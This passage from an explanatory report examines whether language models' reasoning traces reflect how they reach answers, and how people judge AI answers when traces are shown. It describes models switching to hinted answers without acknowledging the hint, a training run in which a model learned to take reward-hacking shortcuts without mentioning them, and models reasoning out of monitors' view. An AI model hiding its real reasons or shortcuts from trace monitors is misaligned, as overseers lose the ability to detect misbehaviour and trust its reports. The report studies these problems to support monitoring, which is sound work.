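Setzmann found no interaction between disclosure and either kind of humanlike design. But if each person saw only one version, the study could reliably detect only interactions of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. It also measured trust and user experience, so it can't show whether a humanlike look makes people more likely to forget or disbelieve what the chatbot disclosed.

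The experiments with children show that explicit correction can greatly reduce belief in a robot's mind, even when the robot has a head, arms and a voice. Van Straten and colleagues used only Nao, so it is unknown whether correction would have worked better with a plain robot. They recommend repeating the test with animal-like and machine-like robots.

Such a comparison could mislead, because the lowest possible score is 1. The script lowered belief in Nao's specific capacities by 1.93 points, from 3.53 to 1.60. If children rated a plain robot at 2.5 to begin with, the script could lower that by 1.5 points at most. Correction would then seem more effective with the humanlike robot only because its ratings started higher. Researchers should therefore also compare the final scores, to see whether children still believed more in Nao's mind than in the plain robot's after the same 14 explanations.

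## Whether a reasoning trace shows how a model works

Observers could rely on R5's display because the program that moved the robot also lit up the diagram. A chatbot has no list of drives to put on a screen. Its makers can show its reasoning trace instead, but how much the trace reveals depends on how the language model produces it.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it runs the question and everything it has generated so far through a series of computations that give every possible token a probability. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning model generates a trace this way, then continues with the answer.

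The trace helps the model because it can only work out so much in one step. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the model gets around this limit by writing down an intermediate result and using it as input for the next step. To multiply 47 by 36, it can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282. It then only has to add the two.

If q is the question, t the trace and a the answer, the probability of a particular trace and answer is

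P(t, a | q) = P(t | q) × P(a | q, t)

A fluent reasoning trace need not contain the cause of the model's answer, because the answer depends directly on the question as well as on the trace. If the question includes a remark that a professor favours option A, the model still has that remark as input when it generates its answer, even if the trace never mentions it.

Training doesn't force a model's reasoning trace to match how the model reaches its answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2025) describes the usual method. The model generates traces and answers for problems with known solutions, a separate program checks the answers, and training makes sequences that end in a correct answer more likely. A trace full of errors therefore gets the same reward as a sound one if both end in the right answer.

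Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which sentences in a trace affect later ones. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the next sentence again. The model always chose the most probable token, so only the deletion could cause a change. One problem asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. One sentence in the trace was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The model still wrote this sentence when the researchers deleted an earlier one that included the distance, presumably because the distance was also in the question. But it wrote something else when they deleted "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

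The example doesn't show that the "hmm" sentence affected the final answer, since a different next sentence could still lead to the same total. Deleting sentences one at a time also can't show how important a fact is if it appears twice, because the model can use the other copy.

### A trace beside a robot's display

| | R5's display | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports from the program that selects R5's actions | The model, by the same process that generates the answer |
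| Vocabulary | Six drive names, each with a defined releaser | Any words, with no defined link to the model's internal state |
| Effect on behaviour | None | The answer partly depends on it |
| What is missing | Lower levels of the plan, which the researchers hid | Anything the model computed without writing it down |
| How to check it | Compare it with the program | Change the question or the trace and see what happens |

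One advantage of the trace over the display is that it takes part in the computation. R5 would behave the same with its screen off, but a model that couldn't write down 1,410 and 282 might get the product wrong.

Disclosure is also harder to separate from humanlike design in a reasoning trace. A manufacturer can remove the warehouse robot's head without changing the screen, but in a trace that contains "hmm" and "let me", the humanlike wording is part of the disclosure. An experimenter could rewrite the trace in impersonal sentences, but then readers would not see the text the model used.

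### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

Researchers can't look up the true cause of a model's answer, so they introduce a known one. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used this method to test 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions.

Suppose a model answers a biology question with C. The experimenter asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, which is wrong. If the model still answers C, Young excludes the case because it doesn't show whether the trace is faithful. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, so the experimenter checks the trace. The trace counts as faithful if it relies on the professor's opinion, and unfaithful if it discusses only cell membranes and concludes that A is correct.

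*CRoS* (2026) tests a way of training models to produce more faithful traces. In one case it reports, the correct answer to a number-sequence problem was 1, and a hint pointed to 0. All seven models compared switched to 0, and most of their traces justified 0 without mentioning the hint.

Young gave each model five kinds of written hint, with 5,976 runs per kind. The table shows how often the models switched to the hinted answer and how often the trace then acknowledged the hint.

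| What the hint told the model | Switches | Acknowledged in trace |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

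The models acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7 percent of 10,276 switches. They switched without acknowledging it in about one in ten runs with a written hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the figures above, another language model judged whether the trace relied on the hint. Young also tried a looser method that counted certain keywords as acknowledgment and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three models. With this method, the overall rate rose to 82.6 percent, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9 to 97.3 percent. Most of the additional professor-hint traces apparently mentioned the professor but gave other grounds for the answer. No human labeled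 a sample to check which method was more accurate.

Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. In a sixth condition, Young only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and models switched to it 186 times in 5,976 runs. If models switch that often by chance, chance would explain more than a quarter of the 650 switches after the "earlier conversation" hint, but few of those after most other hints. The low rate for that hint may therefore understate how faithful the traces were.

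How often a model acknowledges hints also depends on how they are worded and whether they are helpful or harmful, so no single percentage can describe how faithful the model is. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 percent of the time, much more often than in the 2025 study whose design Young followed, and Young thinks more explicit hints were part of the reason. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which the same model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

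### Tasks that need written steps

Hint tests may make traces look less useful than they are, because a model can copy the professor's answer given in a hint without working anything out. A harder task might force it to write down its intermediate results. For example, an AI agent breaking into a network over several hundred commands has to keep track of which passwords it has tried and which machines it controls. If it can only do that in writing, a monitor that reads the trace can find the plan.

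Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They accept that trace monitoring, like every other method of oversight, will miss some misbehaviour, and want developers to use it alongside those other methods. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) adds a reason for confidence in monitoring, which is that a model that struggles to control what appears in its trace will also struggle to keep a plan out of it.

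A developer can estimate how much a model relies on its reasoning trace by testing it with and without one. If the model solves 90 percent of problems with a trace and 15 percent without, most of its correct answers depend on the trace. If it solves 85 percent without, a monitor can't assume that the trace contains the important steps.

That second situation is becoming more common. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models can do more without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, or when their architecture is changed in certain ways. Later stages of training can also give models more control over their traces. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. In the December post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad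 for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) reaches the same conclusion and asks all leading developers to publish how much their models can do without a trace.

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Safety researchers say that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). The case for monitoring traces is therefore strongest for models that need to write out their reasoning, and developers need to test whether each new model does.

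### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can also make a trace less informative by trying to improve how it looks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without properly doing the task, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

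Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61 percent during training, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

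Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 unmentioned. If the total then grew by 26 percent, it would take 126 at the end and leave about 46 unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, but anyone who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved. This calculation is rough because the 26 percent refers to features of the solutions, not a count of shortcuts.

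The run was small and did not contribute to any product. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the amount of shortcut-related wording stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. One pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Training can lower the penalty by removing the shortcut or by removing the words that reveal it, and removing the words may be easier. Similarly, deleting "Protect Motors" from R5's diagram would change the display without changing the robot.

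It doesn't follow that all training on traces is harmful. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report an experiment that rewarded traces for being informative about the model's own output, without penalising any particular content. The researchers measured this with mutual information, which is the amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output:

I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

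H stands for uncertainty. If the trace makes the output certain, the second term is zero and the trace is as informative as it can be. The method made traces easier to monitor in three models that earlier training had made harder to monitor. But a trace can predict an answer perfectly and still leave out its cause. The cell-membrane trace leaves no doubt that the model will choose A, but it doesn't mention the professor.

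Rewarding a trace for sounding friendly or thoughtful might change only its style, whereas Google's penalty gave the model an incentive to omit something. None of these experiments tested the effect of rewarding tone, so a developer who wants a more personable trace should run a hint test before and after the change.

### What reaches the user

Most users never see a raw trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that DeepSeek R1 provides its full trace, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller model may write the summary, and that some products show only a status label such as "planning" or "analysing". In the table's invented example, a user asks for 47 × 36 and says they think it is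 1,700.

| Display | What the user might see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | "Hmm, the user thinks 1,700. 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, so 1,692. But they seem sure..." | Anything the model didn't write down |
| Summary | "Split the multiplication into two parts and compared the result with the user's estimate" | Also the numbers, the hesitation and the reason for it |
| Status label | "Calculating" | Also every step |

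A summary adds a second possible source of error, because it can misrepresent a faithful trace. If 70 of 100 traces mention a hint and the summaries keep 40 of those mentions, the user learns about the hint in 40 cases. But a raw trace can run to several pages even for a simple problem, and a user who stops after the first paragraph may learn less than one who reads a good summary.

In Young's tests, a user who saw only the answer would usually have missed the model's mention of the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of answers. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the instructions told them to select exactly one answer, so a short reply would not have needed to mention the hint.

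Kambhampati and colleagues report that the companies withhold raw traces for proprietary reasons. Hiding the traces may also be useful, because a developer has less reason to train the model to make them look good if customers never see them, and the developer's own monitors can still read them. But people outside the company then can't check whether the summaries are accurate.

### The dispute over calling tokens thoughts

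Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling a model's traces "reasoning" or "thinking". They prefer "intermediate tokens", and argue that the usual names lead people to trust an answer because the text before it resembles a person's notes. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, drew attention to an "aha moment" in one of R1's traces. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but Kambhampati and colleagues say that the model has no such internal state to change, and that the "aha" only adds one more token to its input.

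Their best evidence comes from networks they trained on mazes paired with traces from A*, a standard search algorithm. Each trace lists the squares A* considers on the way to the shortest path. Because A* follows exact rules, they could check every step of a network's own trace. Whether the trace was valid often didn't match whether the path was correct, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

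The researchers then paired each training maze with the search record from a different maze. Networks trained entirely on these swapped records found paths about as well as networks trained on correct ones, or better. Performance fell only when the training data mixed swapped and correct records. The researchers suggest that the networks may benefit from a consistent pattern in the records rather than from the meaning of the steps. Trace length was also a poor guide to difficulty, since networks trained on difficult mazes often produced extremely long traces for an empty grid, where the path is obvious.

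One objection is that these networks were trained only on mazes, while a chatbot learns from a huge amount of human writing in which the steps usually do lead to the conclusion. So although the swapped records show that a trace can help without making sense, a chatbot's traces may still make sense. Kambhampati and colleagues partly answer this objection. They also fine-tuned ordinary language models to answer questions, and the models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers did better than those trained on correct traces. Still, if traces had nothing to do with what caused the answers, Young's models would probably not have mentioned the hints in most of the cases where they switched answers.

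The "aha" argument is also weaker than the maze evidence. A model runs a long computation before it generates each token, and that computation might have detected an error just before the "aha". Experiments on the model's internals could test whether it did. Kambhampati and colleagues have no objection to such research and accept that some passages may correspond to reasoning, but they don't want users to rely on that correspondence.

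Much of the disagreement disappears when the different uses of traces are considered separately. A student who wants to know whether a physics answer is right should check the answer itself, as Kambhampati and colleagues recommend, because a plausible trace can precede a wrong answer. A company looking for signs of sabotage can benefit from a trace that mentions only some of the causes of the model's behavior, since one revealing sentence may be enough to start an investigation. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) rejects this second use too, calling it unwise to depend on traces for monitoring in safety-critical areas without stronger evidence that they match internal computations. That is a good argument against relying on traces alone, but Korbak and colleagues don't propose doing so.

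Banning the word "thinking" might not achieve much either. Lack and colleagues argue that such words can help people use a system, and that people who see a machine as humanlike defer to it only if they also believe it knows better than they do. If so, a trace that reads like an expert's working could mislead people more than one that reads like a friend chatting.

### What robot displays can teach

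The most useful lesson from R5 is to base the display on events that software can record. When a chatbot searches the web, opens a file or runs a test, another program carries out the request and can log it. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude such requests from their criticism because the requests have to mean something outside the model. A line such as "ran 12 tests, 2 failed", written by the program that ran them, is accurate whatever the trace contains. It shows the user what happened, but not why the model requested it.

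Another lesson, from the Bielefeld videos of the robot Johnny, is to explain the display. Someone reading a trace needs to know that it may leave out what decided the answer, and whether it is the model's own text or another model's summary.

People understood R5 better with its display because the display was correct, and Wortham and colleagues could check their answers against R5's program. That improvement doesn't extend to reasoning traces. Nobody has an equivalent program for a language model, though hint experiments can partly replace one because the experimenter knows what changed the answer. Researchers could show people the biology trace and ask why the model chose A. Anyone who cited the cell membranes would have read the trace correctly but be wrong about the model, because the hint had changed its answer.

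## Experiments in which people judge answers with the reasoning shown

Levy and colleagues deleted sentences from reasoning traces to find out which ones affected later text, and also tested whether people could identify those sentences by reading. Other researchers have tested whether seeing the reasoning helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Someone could misjudge how a trace developed and still catch a wrong answer, because spotting an arithmetic mistake doesn't require knowing which sentences led to it.

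### Picking the sentence that mattered

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 multiple-choice questions about a model's reasoning traces for grade-school maths problems. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the only one whose deletion would make the model replace the target with a sentence that meant something different. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. As a hint, participants saw how the replacement sentence began.

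Levy and colleagues took the correct answers from their deletion tests, in which a second language model rated, on a ten-point scale, how similar each new sentence was to the original. They counted a rating of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and left out the cases in between. They checked 200 of these judgments by hand and found no mistakes.

Participants chose correctly 29 percent of the time on average. The best scored 48 percent and the worst 12. Scientific training, experience with AI and extra time on a question made no detectable difference. On half the questions, at least 50 percent of participants picked the same sentence, but the popular choice was right only about 40 percent of the time.

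One of these questions concerned a man buying 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60 percent of the price. DeepSeek-R1 worked out the correct total of $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" This sentence depended on the opening line, "Okay, let's see." Without that line, the model went straight on to state the total. Most participants thought it depended on the sentence that calculated the discounted price. Reading the trace this way was wrong but reasonable, because a person who stops to question a sum usually doubts some part of it.

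Participants scored 37.8 percent on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 percent on traces from Qwen3. Chance would not easily explain a score as far below 25 percent as the Qwen3 one, which suggests that people's normal reading habits made them less likely to pick the correct sentence.

These results don't show whether people would catch a wrong answer, because the models had solved every problem correctly. Many of the changes also affected how the model proceeded rather than its mathematics. People might do better if asked which sentence a number came from.

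### Judging answers to exam problems

Palod and colleagues tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones when they couldn't easily solve the problems themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each eight physics, chemistry and maths problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

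The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw R1's full trace, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
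|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns. Half the answers were right, so overall accuracy is the average of the share of right answers that people accepted (r) and the share of wrong answers that they rejected (1 − w):

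accuracy = (r + 1 − w) / 2

w = 1 + r − 2 × accuracy

The share of wrong answers that people accepted, w, is 53.3 percent without an explanation (1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538) and 55.2 percent with a trace (1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604). Elsewhere in the paper, Palod and colleagues give 54.2 percent without a trace and 54.0 percent with one. Traces therefore increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points, from 60.9 to 76.0 percent, and acceptance of wrong answers by at most two points.

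This conflicts with the researchers' main conclusion. They claim that traces make people accept more answers, whether correct or not, and significantly increase "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in their figures, false trust was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3 percent, compared with 41.9 percent in the group with a trace. They suggest in a footnote that people without an explanation knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. But they recruited all the participants for that lack of knowledge, so it can't explain a difference between the groups.

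The experiment was also too small to show that traces are harmless. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the two-point rise has a margin of error of about 14 points. The researchers would have needed roughly 390 people per group, instead of 25, to reliably detect a true rise of five points. The rise in acceptance of right answers is somewhat larger than its margin of error, but that margin would be wider if it accounted for each person making several judgments. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

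A more defensible criticism of traces is that they didn't help people catch errors. People who read a trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, even though they knew each mistake would cost them money.

### Readers who found the trace helpful

The best evidence that traces can persuade people of wrong answers comes from asking participants, after each judgment, whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Readers of traces said yes 56.5 percent of the time. In those cases, they had judged the AI to be right 86.7 percent of the time, and 43.9 percent of the answers they accepted were wrong. Together with their overall accuracy of 55.8 percent, these figures show that they had accepted about 89 percent of the right answers and 84 percent of the wrong ones. When they didn't find the trace helpful, they had accepted about 53 percent of the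 right answers and 22 percent of the wrong ones.

A trace that seemed clear was therefore almost as convincing when it led to a wrong answer as when it led to a right one. However, participants gave this rating after making their judgment, so the figures can't show whether the reasoning persuaded them to accept the answer or whether accepting the answer made them more inclined to call the reasoning helpful.

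About 56 percent of the unhelpful traces accompanied a wrong answer, compared with 45 percent of the helpful ones. R1 may ramble or contradict itself more when its answer is wrong, and readers may notice this even if they can't follow the physics. If so, a tidy summary could remove that warning sign, which would fit the small gain in the group that saw summaries.

The one-sided arguments caused a clearer misunderstanding. In 83 percent of cases, readers said these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, a higher rate than for any other kind of explanation. But a different model had written the arguments using only the problem and R1's answer, so they contained no information about how R1 had found that answer.

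### Why arguments for and against exposed more errors

Palod and colleagues told the model to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't, so that the argument would be one-sided. A reader could tell a right answer from a wrong one only by finding a weakness in the argument, which is hard in an unfamiliar subject.

Asking for a case against the answer as well gives the reader something to compare. The model may find the actual mistake in a wrong answer, but for a right answer it can only list mistakes that somebody might have made. In a published example, R1 had correctly solved an integral, and the case against its answer was that the result would differ if one step came out as −1 instead of 1. Even a reader who has forgotten calculus can see that this objection is hypothetical, whereas "this step gives −1, not 1" would claim a specific error worth checking.

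Participants accepted 57.3 percent of answers shown with arguments for and against, the same share as with no explanation, but they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. This suggests the objections didn't simply make people more suspicious. Compared with a trace, the two-sided format lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about eight percentage points, so overall accuracy was the same. The format would suit someone checking a drug dose, where missing an error does far more harm than rechecking a correct answer.

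The reduction in accepted errors from 53 to 47 percent is again within the margin of error, but an earlier experiment found an effect in the same direction. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims and found that they relied too much on a language model's explanation when it was wrong. Showing them explanations of both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance. These paired explanations didn't significantly outperform a search engine, though, so people who can look up the facts may not need them.

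### When people know something the AI doesn't

Someone working with an AI often has information that the AI lacks. For example, a manager may have met a job candidate, while the AI has only the CV. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people neglect such knowledge.

In their experiment, 752 people made 40 hiring decisions each. For the first 20, they and the AI saw the candidate's scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, along with ten past decisions. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI didn't have. Participants always decided before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their decision. They earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

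A formula determined whom the company should hire. It gave education a weight of 1, experience 1.2 and fit 1.5, but the AI did not have the fit score, the most important of the three. In one example, the AI recommended rejecting a candidate with 1 for education and 3 for experience because the company had turned down somebody with the same experience and 4 for education. If the earlier candidate scored 1 for fit and the new one scored 5, the new candidate would lose 3 points for education, gain 6 for fit, and be the better choice. The AI's reasoning sounds sensible and its comparison is accurate for the scores it had, but nothing in the reasoning reveals this problem.

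When participants knew the fit score, their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3 percent if they saw one paragraph, and 81.7 percent if they saw a longer version with three arguments. The increase is statistically convincing but small, less than one extra agreement in 20 decisions. Tripling the number of arguments made no detectable difference.

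Knowing the fit score raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with short reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. But part of the gap may exist because people who saw reasoning had less room to improve. Reasoning had already modestly raised their accuracy in the first 20 decisions, when following the better-performing AI was a good idea. Directly comparing the groups' final accuracy in the later decisions, including how often they followed the AI when it was wrong, would give better evidence of harm.

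The agreement figures are still worrying because participants had already committed to an answer and knew exactly what the AI was missing, so they had good reason to be careful. At work, people often have to notice for themselves that the AI is missing something.

### Missing steps and confident wording

In the hiring experiment, sound reasoning could still lead to the wrong decision. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, put flaws into the reasoning to see whether people would notice. They showed each of 800 people one picture and a short description of a social situation, with an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had one flaw, which could be a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from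 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About one in six people reported an error when the reasoning was sound. Compared with that rate, reports of an error were 24 percentage points higher when a step was missing, and more than 50 points higher when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail. Readers can find a contradiction on the page or check an invented detail against the picture, but they have to work out for themselves what a missing step should have been. An unfaithful trace that leaves out the real reason for an answer has the same kind of gap, so readers will find it hard to notice.

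When Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six AI models, missing steps were also the most common flaw, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 percent of cases. Some of these steps may have been too obvious to state, and the researchers acknowledge that this could also explain why participants overlooked them.

People who reported an error in flawed reasoning trusted the system less than those who missed it. Their average trust rating was 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who missed the error, which was close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove that finding an error lowers trust. Someone who disagrees with a moral verdict may read the reasoning more critically and so find more errors.

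The experiment also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, using words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". People reported an error 50.4 percent of the time with hedged wording, 47.0 percent with neutral wording and 40.5 percent with confident wording. The wording had no detectable effect on agreement or trust.

Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording discourages scrutiny, but these percentages seem to include people who read sound reasoning. The percentages average about 46 percent, close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58 percent for the three flawed kinds. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. Park and colleagues report that the effect was largest for missing steps, which supports their interpretation. Still, a designer would need to see the rates of both false alarms and missed flaws before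 deciding that hedged wording helps people judge more accurately.

The wording of the question may matter too. When the researchers gave the same task to AI models, the models caught 31 percent of missing steps if asked generally to find errors, and 79 percent, with no more false alarms, if the request described the possible kinds of error. When asked specifically about missing steps, they caught 90 percent but also raised false alarms on half of the sound reasoning. The researchers did not try these prompts on the human participants. An interface could easily ask people "Is anything missing?", but this might produce more false alarms.

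### The kind of task

Differences between tasks explain some of the disagreement among these studies. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test with puzzles in which people choose the missing picture in a pattern. The AI answered 60 percent of each set correctly. Its explanations were short justifications rather than raw traces.

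On the logic questions, people adopted 62.5 percent of the AI's right answers without an explanation and 89.2 percent with one. They replaced 27.5 percent of its wrong answers with the correct one without an explanation and 47.5 percent with one. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 percent, and people with explanations did better than the AI alone. This is the clearest example of reasoning helping people rely on an AI appropriately, although each group had only 20 people and those with explanations still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

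On the picture puzzles, explanations didn't improve accuracy more than seeing the AI's answer alone did. In a separate experiment with 27 students, adding an explanation raised confidence but not accuracy. The results for logic questions and picture puzzles may have differed because a reader can compare a verbal argument with the words of a logic question, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. However, the researchers also used different AI models for the two tasks, and the explanations may have differed in quality.

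### What the reader can check

Many people can find errors in reasoning when they know the subject well enough. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 university students to check solutions to grade-school maths problems. Students identified the exact wrong step 66.1 percent of the time with plain step-by-step text, and 85.2 percent of the time with an interactive diagram that connected each number to the calculation it came from.

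The students' scores for judging solutions right or wrong are less informative, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. Students scored 73.5 percent with plain text and 85.6 percent with the diagram, but someone who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90 percent. The study also had no group that saw only the answers, so it shows that presentation matters but not how much the reasoning helped.

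People don't always prefer the presentation that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats in a study of 50 people. Participants located 95.5 percent of planted errors in ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but only 57.1 percent in a format that began with a plan. They also raised more false alarms with the plan (19.2 percent, compared with 7.7 percent), yet slightly more of them preferred it. Detection rates would probably be lower in normal use, because each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, only some of which contained an error, and could compare them.

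Evidence that people can check can partly substitute for expertise. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people relied no more on incorrect advice when an explanation quoted relevant evidence and connected it to the AI's verdict than when they saw no explanation. But evidence doesn't make every explanation safe, since *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people who had a source document trusted and accepted an AI's answers more when they also saw its explanation.

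Palod and colleagues found that traces seemed to help the people least able to check them. Among participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7 percent without an explanation and 58.9 percent with a trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80.0 percent without an explanation and 63.6 percent with a trace. The last figure may rest on as few as 11 judgments, so it is weak evidence that traces confuse people who already know the answer. It seems more plausible that these people had little use for a trace.

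### How often the AI is wrong

The value of an explanation also depends on the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong with probability e, the share of answers that people judge correctly is

(1 − e) × r + e × (1 − w)

The next table applies this formula to the acceptance rates from the exam problems. The rows for 10 and 80 percent are projections that assume people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

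| AI's error rate | Nothing shown | Reasoning trace | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.5% | 72.9% | 66.2% |
| 50% | 53.8% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| 80% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 56.0% |

When the AI is fairly reliable, people shown the trace have the highest overall accuracy, because the trace encourages them to accept answers and most answers are right. Arguments for and against work better when the AI is unreliable, because they lead people to reject more wrong answers. But at a 10 percent error rate, a person who accepted every answer would score 90 percent, more than any group in the table, without catching any errors. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of human oversight when the AI is usually right.

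The assumption that acceptance rates stay constant as errors become rarer is doubtful. People probably start looking for errors when they find them in nine solutions out of ten, and may stop looking when they see only one a month. Most of these experiments used error rates between 40 and 90 percent, partly because researchers need enough errors to study. The experiments may therefore overestimate how carefully people read the reasoning of a more reliable system.

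Even a reliable system does badly on some questions, and a company may send those to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers helped them on the questions it had got right, but didn't meaningfully help on the others. This pattern didn't appear when people worked on parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. For difficult cases, it may be better to hide the AI's answer until the person has done some of the work, although the hiring experiment shows that making an independent decision first isn't complete protection.

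### Humanlike wording in all the versions

None of these experiments tests whether a humanlike presentation changes the effect of showing reasoning. Chen and colleagues come closest. They had a model rewrite the AI's reasoning in the first person, as if it were working out the decision on the spot, and showed the text word by word. But both the short and the long versions used this style, and the group without reasoning saw the message "AI is thinking". So the increase in agreement could have come from the arguments, from the impression of a colleague thinking aloud, or from both.

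The exam experiment included two styles. R1's traces contained phrases such as "But wait", while the published example of a summary was impersonal. People accepted more right answers when they saw the traces, but the traces were also much longer and included calculations that the summaries left out. Park and colleagues compared confident and hedged wording, but the two can sound equally human.

A direct test would show two groups the same calculations in the same order, written with "I", "hmm" and "wait" for one group and in impersonal sentences for the other. Two more groups would see only the answer, introduced by either a first-person or an impersonal sentence, to show whether the style affects people without the reasoning. Half of the answers would be wrong. If people accepted more wrong answers with first-person reasoning than with impersonal reasoning, and the style made a smaller difference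 or none in the groups without reasoning, the humanlike style would be making the reasoning less useful for spotting wrong answers.

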